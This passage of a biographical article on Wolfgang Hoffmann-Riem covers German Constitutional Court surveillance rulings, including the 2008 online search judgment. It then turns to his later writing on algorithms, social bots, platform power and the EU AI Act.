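He had a point about balancing, which gives judges a lot of discretion, but the wine list decision illustrates Kahl's complaint. Whether information is accurate and whether a ministry is responsible for publishing it are questions about whether the state acted lawfully. The Senate used them to decide whether the bottlers' rights were affected at all. In 2018 the Court partly returned to the usual stages of review. It treated a duty to publish firms' breaches of food law as equivalent to an encroachment on their freedom of occupation, and found the statute flawed because it set no deadline for removing the entries.

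### Surveillance before and after 11 September 2001

Parliament had amended the Basic Law in 1998 so that investigators could bug homes. On 3 March 2004 the Senate upheld the amendment but found much of the legislation based on it unconstitutional. The Senate held that every person has a core area of private life that the state may not enter for any purpose, and that a confidential conversation between spouses at home normally belongs to it. Investigators must stop listening when such a conversation begins and must delete what they have recorded. They may bug homes only to solve particularly serious crimes. Two judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented because they would have struck down the constitutional amendment as well. The ruling made bugging more laborious for the police, since an officer often has to listen live, with an interpreter if necessary, instead of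 leaving a recorder running.

The case decided on 4 April 2006 arose from the attacks on New York and Washington of 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers had lived unnoticed as students in Hamburg, and the police wanted to find others like them. In North Rhine-Westphalia they obtained about 5.2 million records from universities, registration offices and the register of foreigners. Computers searched these for men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, were Muslim and came from certain countries. A Moroccan student lodged a constitutional complaint. The Senate held that such screening infringes informational self-determination, the right it had recognised in 1983 to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. It ruled that the general threat after the attacks did not justify the screening, which requires a concrete danger, for example when facts suggest that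 someone is preparing an attack.

Judge Evelyn Haas dissented in favour of stronger powers. She considered the intrusion slight, since computers discarded most of the records without anyone looking at them, and she warned that the majority was leaving the state largely defenceless against terrorist attacks. The best argument for her side is that a "sleeper" gives no sign of danger, so a power that requires such signs comes too late to find him. But police forces across Germany had carried out the screening without uncovering a single sleeper, which counts against her position.

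### The online search judgment

In December 2006 North Rhine-Westphalia became the first German state to allow its domestic intelligence agency to hack computers. The same provision let the agency secretly monitor the internet. Federal authorities had already searched a few computers remotely without specific legislation, until the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the Code of Criminal Procedure gave no basis for such searches. When the Constitutional Court asked the heads of the federal police and intelligence agencies about these searches, they said they had no permission to testify.

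The complainants included the journalist Bettina Winsemann and the former interior minister Gerhart Baum, according to EDRi's *Germany*. On 27 February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) declared the provision void and established a new fundamental right.

The Senate first examined the existing rights and found a gap in each. The secrecy of telecommunications protects a message in transit, but not a diary file that its author never sends, or an email stored on the recipient's computer after it arrives. The inviolability of the home protects a physical space, but an agency that breaks into a laptop through the network enters no room, and often does not know whether the laptop is in a bedroom or on a train. The protection of privacy covers private matters, but nobody can tell in advance which files are private, and some become revealing only in combination.

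That left informational self-determination, where the reasoning is harder to follow. According to the Senate, that right guards against individual collections of data. But people depend on their computers and entrust so much to them, often without noticing, that an intruder gets an extensive picture of a person at once and needs no further collection. *Die "Online-Durchsuchung" und die Angst vor dem Überwachungsstaat (2008)* reports a critic's objection that the new right devalued the old one. The objection has some force, because only two years earlier the Senate had used informational self-determination to impose a strict threshold on the screening of millions of records, and it could have set a stricter one for hacking.

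The new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, or IT-system right, nevertheless adds protection because it covers the integrity of the machine as well as the confidentiality of its data. The state encroaches on that integrity as soon as it gains the ability to use the system's functions or contents, even if it has not read a file. By then it has overcome the main technical obstacle, and it or somebody else could alter or delete data as well as copy them. The right covers systems that can hold enough personal data, of enough kinds, to reveal significant parts of a person's life, such as personal computers and versatile mobile phones. The electronics of an unconnected household appliance do not qualify. The right protects only users who treat the system as their own, but it extends to other people's systems through which they use it.

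The state may still hack in secret, under these conditions:

- Facts must point to a concrete danger to life, limb or freedom, or to public interests on which the existence of the state or of human beings depends, such as essential supplies.
- A judge must in principle approve the search beforehand, or an equally independent body. In an emergency the review may follow afterwards.
- The statute must protect the core area of private life. Investigators should avoid collecting such material where they can, and must delete at once whatever they collect by accident and not use it.

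The Senate gave the agencies some leeway on the first condition. They need not show that the harm is likely to happen soon, only that facts indicate a specific kind of event, foreseeable in time, and the involvement of particular people whom the agency can target. Evidence that two known men have acquired explosives and are watching a railway station would probably be enough, but a rumour that somebody somewhere is planning something would not. The Senate refused to set a lower threshold for intelligence agencies, whose work normally begins before any concrete danger exists, because the intrusion is the same for the person affected.

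The North Rhine-Westphalian law met none of these conditions. It was also so unclear that officials would have had to work out for themselves which fundamental right they were restricting before they knew which rules applied. The court also struck down the power to monitor the internet, because it would have let agents read a closed chatroom with a stolen password. Agents may still read open websites, or enter a closed chatroom if a participant freely gives them access.

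The Senate counted the danger to people who are not under investigation among the drawbacks of hacking. An agency that breaks in through an unknown flaw in an operating system has a reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves everyone else who uses the system exposed. The Senate did not forbid the use of such flaws. In 2021 the Court added that the state has a duty to help protect users' systems from attacks by others.

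Almost everybody claimed the ruling as a victory. The Green politician Volker Beck called it a resounding slap in the face for Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble, although Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, pointed out that the Court had not ruled out online searches in principle. Schäuble said in the Associated Press report *Court* that he expected wider acceptance for his planned federal law after the ruling. The Bavarian police union said in *BVerfG bestätigt GdP-Auffassung bei Online-Durchsuchung* (2008) that the judges had essentially confirmed its view.

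Schäuble read the situation correctly. From January 2009 the Federal Criminal Police Office had a statutory power to search computers remotely, with a threshold that closely followed the judgment. Steinke (2012) sees this as part of a pattern in which the Court, since 1983, has demanded a statute whenever the state collects data, but passing one is usually enough to make the collection lawful. This is too gloomy about the judgment, whose conditions exclude routine use of the power, but it fairly describes how German surveillance law has grown.

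### Number plates and telephone records

On 11 March 2008, three weeks before Hoffmann-Riem left, the Senate issued two more decisions in cases he had prepared. Police in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein were using cameras to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. The Senate struck down both states' rules because they did not adequately limit when, or for what purposes, police could scan plates. According to the headnotes in *Vorschriften zur automatisierten Erfassung von Kfz-Kennzeichen nichtig* (2008), however, scanning does not encroach on a driver's right to informational self-determination if the plate is compared immediately, produces no match and is deleted at once without trace.

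The Court abandoned this point in December 2018, in cases from Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse. It now holds that the check encroaches on every driver's right, even when there is no match, because the police deliberately include all drivers, and people should be able to drive without having to prove through an automated check that nobody is looking for them. As with the wine list, the Senate of Hoffmann-Riem's time had found no encroachment and so required no justification, but its successors did require one.

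The other decision of that day dealt with data retention. Since January 2008, under a European directive, telephone companies had to store for six months who had called whom and when. The Senate issued an interim order under which the companies had to go on storing the data but could pass them to prosecutors only in investigations of serious crimes. The final judgment followed on 2 March 2010, almost two years after Hoffmann-Riem had left, but the appendix to his publication list gives its volume and page with the date of the interim order. In the judgment, the Court declared the German rules void and required the companies to delete the data. It did not find six months of storage unconstitutional as such, but asked for better security, narrower purposes and more transparency. Two judges who had sat in the online search case, Wilhelm Schluckebier and Michael Eichberger, dissented, partly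 because they thought the majority left parliament too little room to fight crime.

### The surveillance rulings since

In 2016 the Court reviewed the federal police's power to hack computers. It accepted the power in principle and kept its 2008 threshold, but objected that the people who sifted out intimate material were not independent enough.

The judgment of 16 February 2023 concerned software that searches and links police databases. Hesse was using a version supplied by the American company Palantir. Although the police already held the data lawfully, the Court treated linking it as a separate encroachment, because this can produce knowledge that no single file contains. How much danger the police must show depends on how much data the software uses and what it can do with it. The rules of Hesse and Hamburg set no adequate threshold. The Court relied on the older right to informational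 self-determination rather than the IT-system right, because nobody had broken into a device. The critic of 2008 had feared that the older right would lose its use, but it clearly has not.

In 2008 the Senate had also made an exception for spyware that intercepts only calls and messages in progress, for instance before a phone encrypts them. Such spyware had to comply only with the secrecy of telecommunications. In two decisions of 24 June 2025, the Court abandoned the exception and applied the IT-system right as well, because the authority still has to break into the device. It upheld the power of the North Rhine-Westphalian police to use such spyware against terrorist threats, but struck down its use in criminal investigations of offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also objected to the prosecutors' power to search whole computers, because the statute did not name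 the secrecy of telecommunications as a right it restricted. In 2008 the Senate had criticised North Rhine-Westphalia's internet monitoring rule for the same omission.

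## Writing on algorithms and artificial intelligence after the Court

In 2007, a year before he left the Court, Hoffmann-Riem joined the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises states on constitutional law, and stayed until 2019. He was a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin in 2009 and 2010. Since mid-2012 he has been an affiliate professor at Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg. The Hans-Bredow-Institut lists the Grand Cross of the Order of Merit and the Emil von Sauer Prize among his honours.

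After leaving the Court, Hoffmann-Riem first published two large collections of his earlier work, with 891 pages of papers on media law in 2009 and 1,442 pages of other writings in 2010. A long book on law and innovation followed in 2016. Around then he turned to digital technology, starting with a concept he already had, regulated self-regulation. His chapter on regulated self-regulation in the digital context appeared in *Neue Macht- und Verantwortungsstrukturen in der digitalen Welt* (Fehling and Schliesky, 2016), the record of a Hamburg symposium.

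In 2017 he published the article "Verhaltenssteuerung durch Algorithmen" ("Steering Behaviour through Algorithms"), about software that influences what people do, know or choose, for example by ranking or filtering. He edited a volume on the regulation of big data in 2018 and published an English chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Law and Regulation", in 2020. In March 2020 his former students held a workshop at Bucerius Law School for his 80th birthday.

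He reworked much of this into a 380-page book, *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (Hoffmann-Riem, 2022), roughly "Law in the Pull of the Digital Transformation". He finished it in November 2021, and it is free to read online. He uses "digital transformation" to mean the combined technical and social change that digital technologies cause, including change in law.

### Rules in words and rules in software

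If an authority may refuse a licence to anyone who is not "reliable", an official can weigh an old tax debt against ten years of honest trading, look at earlier cases, hear the applicant and defend the result in court. A programmer automating the decision has to settle in advance which debts count and above what amount.

Hoffmann-Riem bases his account of law and software on the difference between interpreting legal terms and executing code. Legal terms are often open, and officials and judges give them meaning through precedent, procedure, experience and argument. Courts can even change a norm's meaning while its wording stays the same. The law allows a range of defensible decisions, and two careful officials may reach different ones. Conventional software needs unambiguous symbols and predefined steps. Its developers build their values and experiences into the program, which then applies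 them without the context they came from.

He sees both gains and losses in this. A program has no hidden motives that could sway it as they can sway an official. But if it contains a discriminatory criterion, it applies that criterion to every applicant. Software can also be stricter than the law it enforces, as when a copy lock blocks uses that copyright permits. Driverless cars raise a further difficulty because someone must decide beforehand whom the car will hit if it cannot avoid everyone. A court can find that a human driver in that position acted unlawfully without being to blame, but a choice made calmly in advance is much harder to excuse.

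A German research centre for public-sector IT has proposed writing statutes in standardised terms that computers can process directly. Hoffmann-Riem rejects this as a general solution because the law would no longer be able to deal with different contexts and new conditions. He accepts that some norms leave nothing to interpret, for instance where they contain a number. On this view, automation suits a speed limit but not a requirement of "reliability".

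For the cases in between he adopts three terms from the Data Ethics Commission, which the German government had set up:

- **Algorithm-based decisions:** a person decides, using information that software has calculated.
- **Algorithm-driven decisions:** a person still decides, but the software's result leaves little room in practice.
- **Algorithm-determined decisions:** the software decides without human influence.

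He calls the terms helpful but still very coarse. The line between the first two is especially hard to draw because it depends on how people behave. Several American states, for example, use software to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. A judge who treats the score as one fact among many makes an algorithm-based decision, while one who always follows it makes an algorithm-driven decision. Legislators who regulate only the program will overlook this difference in how judges use it.

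The book predates the release of ChatGPT by a year, and this part is now the most dated. Hoffmann-Riem discussed software agents that learn, find their own solutions and free themselves from their "human patron". He thought they lacked tacit knowledge, intuition and empathy, at least so far, and could only simulate deliberation in a group. Language models now work with vague terms in ordinary language without anyone first breaking those terms into fixed steps. Much of the technical contrast between law and software has therefore disappeared.

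He had already responded in a footnote that even if computers learned to interpret meaning, their interpretation would differ in quality from interpretation that grows out of dealings between people. That may be a good reason to want a human judge who must listen and give reasons, but it does not show that the human judge decides better. Elsewhere in the book he asks whether algorithmic decisions could match or exceed the quality of traditional ones. His own effect-oriented approach requires him to ask this, but he leaves the question open.

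### Steering opinion with bots

Hoffmann-Riem separates three levels of effects, using the example of a subsidy. The output is the decision to grant it. The impact is what the recipient does with the money and what happens to a competitor who gets none. The outcome is the longer-term effect on a whole area of society. For example, flat-sharing through Airbnb has an impact on the host and the guest, and its outcome can include higher rents across a city. Lawyers are used to the first two levels because a court case normally has a claimant whom somebody has harmed.

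His example of bots in the 2016 Brexit referendum campaign shows why he wants lawyers to consider the third. Social bots are programs that imitate human users of a social network. They send contact requests, disrupt discussions with false or provocative posts, and share messages to make them look widely supported. He explains the danger with the "spiral of silence", the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet.

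An example with invented numbers shows how the two could combine. Suppose 1,000 people post about a referendum, 550 for remaining and 450 for leaving. Somebody adds 200 bots that post for leaving, so leaving appears to be ahead by 650 to 550. If a fifth of the remain supporters then think they are outnumbered and stop posting, 440 are left. Leaving now leads among the people still posting, by 450 to 440, although nobody has changed their mind and no single user has been harmed enough to justify a lawsuit.

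Hoffmann-Riem concludes that the law must respond where bots fake majorities or spread disinformation. He favours bans on manipulation and a duty to label bots, which Germany's 2020 media treaty between the federal states already imposed for social networks. Operators who want to deceive voters will not label their bots voluntarily, so the duty depends on whether the platform or an authority can find the bots. The example of the bots shows how they could influence voters, but not how many votes they moved. Hoffmann-Riem is similarly careful about "filter bubbles", in which personalised selection is said to cut people off from other views. He notes that users also get information from conversations and traditional media, and thinks much more research is needed.

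### Markets without prices

Hoffmann-Riem regards the power of the companies that run online platforms as the central problem of the digital transformation. He explains this power partly in economic terms. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, a company strong in one market can use its strength to enter another, and large firms buy promising start-ups before they become rivals. Unlike crude oil, to which people often compare them, data are not consumed when used. The same data can therefore go into many products and gain value in the process.

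Hoffmann-Riem also argues that the internet economy would very probably have developed without its present concentration of power if companies had had to deal with users through prices. Prices normally let buyers compare offers and judge whether a deal is fair. A search engine instead gives users answers without charging them, collects their data and attention, and earns its money from advertisers. Users know neither what an answer costs the company nor what their data will earn it, so they cannot bargain.

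This is too confident. He concedes that data have no uniform value and that one user's data usually contribute little to a company's profit. Many people would probably accept the same terms for a few euros a year. A large network would also keep its advantage if everyone paid to use it. He is much more convincing on why users cannot judge the bargain than on what a price would have changed.

Hoffmann-Riem agrees with scholars who reject giving people property rights in their personal data. He also expects little from the German consumer rules of 2021, which treat personal data as a form of payment for digital services, because they do not help users work out what they are giving in exchange.

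### Fundamental rights against companies

Fundamental rights bind the state, and companies can invoke them too. But German courts have long held that these rights also oblige the state to protect people from one another, and that judges must take them into account when applying private law, which lawyers call indirect effect.

Hoffmann-Riem follows the Federal Constitutional Court's recent steps towards giving powerful private companies obligations like the state's. In late 2019 the Court said that a company's obligations can come close to the state's, or even equal them, if it gains a similarly dominant position or provides the framework for public communication. Earlier that year, in a case about Facebook, the Court had left open what such obligations would mean for social networks. He expects stricter obligations, graded by a company's power and how it uses that power. A service that passes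 on messages without selecting them should have fewer duties than one that ranks them or favours its own products.

Hoffmann-Riem does not propose binding companies directly, as if they were public authorities. He argues that this would have serious consequences for the whole legal order and that the constitution does not require it. His restraint makes sense, because a newspaper or a small forum must be free to prefer some opinions to others, and a rule written for Facebook could easily apply to them too.

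He also looks for support in the Court's climate decision of March 2021, which obliged the state to act now to protect the freedom of future generations. In his view, dominant platforms can similarly narrow future freedom. He acknowledges that the Basic Law has an article on protecting the natural foundations of life but none on digital technology. The climate decision also differs in that the Court could work with a limited remaining emissions budget, while nobody can calculate how much freedom of communication a dominant platform will have taken away by 2040.

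### Platforms as private lawmakers

The state can meet its duty through regulated self-regulation, and the EU's data protection regulation offers a procedure for it. An industry association may draft a code of conduct and submit it to the supervisory authority, which approves the code if its safeguards are adequate. The European Commission can then declare a code that covers several countries valid throughout the Union. However, no association has to take part, so the scheme has the same weakness as the eco-audit.

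Courts can set limits as well. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook may delete posts and suspend accounts under its own standards, but only if it follows a fair procedure. The company must tell users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a suspension beforehand, give its reasons, and reconsider if they object. Hoffmann-Riem is more critical of the European Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that Google must remove certain links on request. The ruling lets the company make the first decision about what the public can find, and he considers this a problem for freedom of expression. He also warns about competition cases that end in voluntary commitments, since a company may use its power as fully as it can if it expects to settle on easy terms.

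These are partial successes in what he regards as a general failure. He draws on the sociologist Ulrich Dolata and the lawyer Heike Schweitzer, who describe platforms as private lawmakers. The platforms' terms of use, rating systems and payment procedures determine how millions of people deal with one another, and much of this is built into the design without prior debate. Hoffmann-Riem calls this "governance without government".

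The diagnosis poses a problem for his preferred instrument, regulated self-regulation, which works only if the state can impose the goals and sanctions. He says that states have so far failed to do this with the global platforms. He therefore welcomed the European Commission's plans for binding rules on digital markets and services, which apply to any company serving Europeans, wherever it is based. The Union adopted both sets of rules in 2022.

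### From data protection to the AI Act

Hoffmann-Riem values data protection law, Germany's first legal response to computers, but argues that it is now too narrow. Because it protects informational self-determination, it covers only data about people. Many systems use data about machines, traffic or weather, and those systems can still discriminate, concentrate power or endanger a hospital's electricity supply. He wants the law to regulate algorithmic systems and their consequences in each field, from schools to medicine, and to protect shared goods such as democracy as well as individual rights.

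This breadth reduces clarity. An authority can usually tell whether information concerns an identifiable person. But almost every organisation uses algorithmic systems, so a law covering all of them needs some other criterion for where to intervene.

The European Commission's draft AI regulation of April 2021 used risk for this purpose. It banned some practices and imposed strict duties on high-risk systems, but few or none on the rest. Hoffmann-Riem noted with interest that the draft's rules often depended on consequences. For example, the draft banned subliminal influence only where it was meant to steer people in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. But in his preface he called the European proposals then under negotiation still insufficient.

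The AI Act of 2024 addressed his concerns better than the draft had. The ban on manipulation now covers deceptive techniques and any significant harm. The Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks to society as a whole, which belong to what he calls the outcome level. The Act still does little about the companies' economic power, which it leaves to other laws. It also covers only AI, so it excludes a simple bot that reposts messages according to fixed human instructions, even if the bot misleads many voters. His broader category of algorithmic systems would include such a bot.

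According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment of July 2026 added a ban on apps that generate nude images of people but postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those dates fall at least six years after Hoffmann-Riem complained that Europe had started to regulate the digital economy too late.

### Whether existing law is enough

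Olaf Scholz, then Hamburg's First Mayor and later Chancellor, did not share Hoffmann-Riem's sense of upheaval. When he opened the symposium that Fehling and Schliesky documented, he warned against talk of a digital "zero hour". He said that the country's values apply whatever the technology and that democratic states have no reason to belittle themselves. Hamburg had told Uber that one of its services broke the law on passenger transport, while the operator of a taxi app had found a lawful way to work. Scholz recommended going step by step and dismissed most grand designs for a new media order as academic exercises without political relevance.

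Eifert (2020), in *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, the volume from the birthday workshop, gives a more theoretical reason to expect gradual change. He writes that transformation is routine in law, since most legislation amends earlier legislation, and that law's many interconnected rules favour development over complete replacement. Disruption, a break with the existing path, is harder because the surrounding rules no longer give support. He thinks both kinds of change are happening at once. Hoffmann-Riem also took up both terms in his own chapter, "Digitale Disruption und Transformation".

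In the 2022 book, he argues that courts can and should adapt old norms to new conditions, but that nobody can be sure this will be enough for changes as deep as the present ones. Where it is not, he thinks parliaments must act. His own career offers good evidence that adapting old norms can be enough, since the IT-system right of 2008 came from two articles of the Basic Law whose wording had nothing to do with computers. But that judgment restrained a state agency, which German courts can control. Limiting what a global platform does with its ranking took new legislation, so he was right that interpretation would not be enough there. He and Scholz also disagree less than their language suggests, since Scholz too wanted general principles that self-regulation and legislation would then put into practice.

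The legal theorist Thomas Vesting raised a different objection in Eifert's volume. He argued that gathering experience from one field after another cannot show how digital technology will change the law, because one first needs an idea of what to look for. Hoffmann-Riem's book, which draws many examples from different sectors, is open to this criticism. But a legislator who has to write rules for social bots next year, too soon to wait for a theory of the new legal culture, can use an account of how bots work.

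### Readers in Spain and Brazil

Hoffmann-Riem has also published his work on digital law abroad. His book on big data appeared in Spain in 2018, followed in 2022 by one on law and the digital transformation, edited by Antonio López Pina. In Brazil, his *Teoria Geral do Direito Digital* ("General Theory of Digital Law") appeared in 2020, and a longer second edition followed within a year. In 2024 he was preparing another Brazilian volume, on how administrative law generates knowledge, with Ricardo Campos and Rafael Valim. The quick second edition of *Teoria Geral* suggests that the book found readers, but it is little evidence of whether Brazilian courts or legislators have used it.

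The Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul gave him an honorary doctorate in 2024. On 8 July 2026 Leuphana University announced that it would award him another, citing mainly his work as a constitutional judge and his efforts to reform German law. His profile at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, updated on 24 September 2026, lists only the Brazilian doctorate, so Leuphana may not have awarded its own by then.
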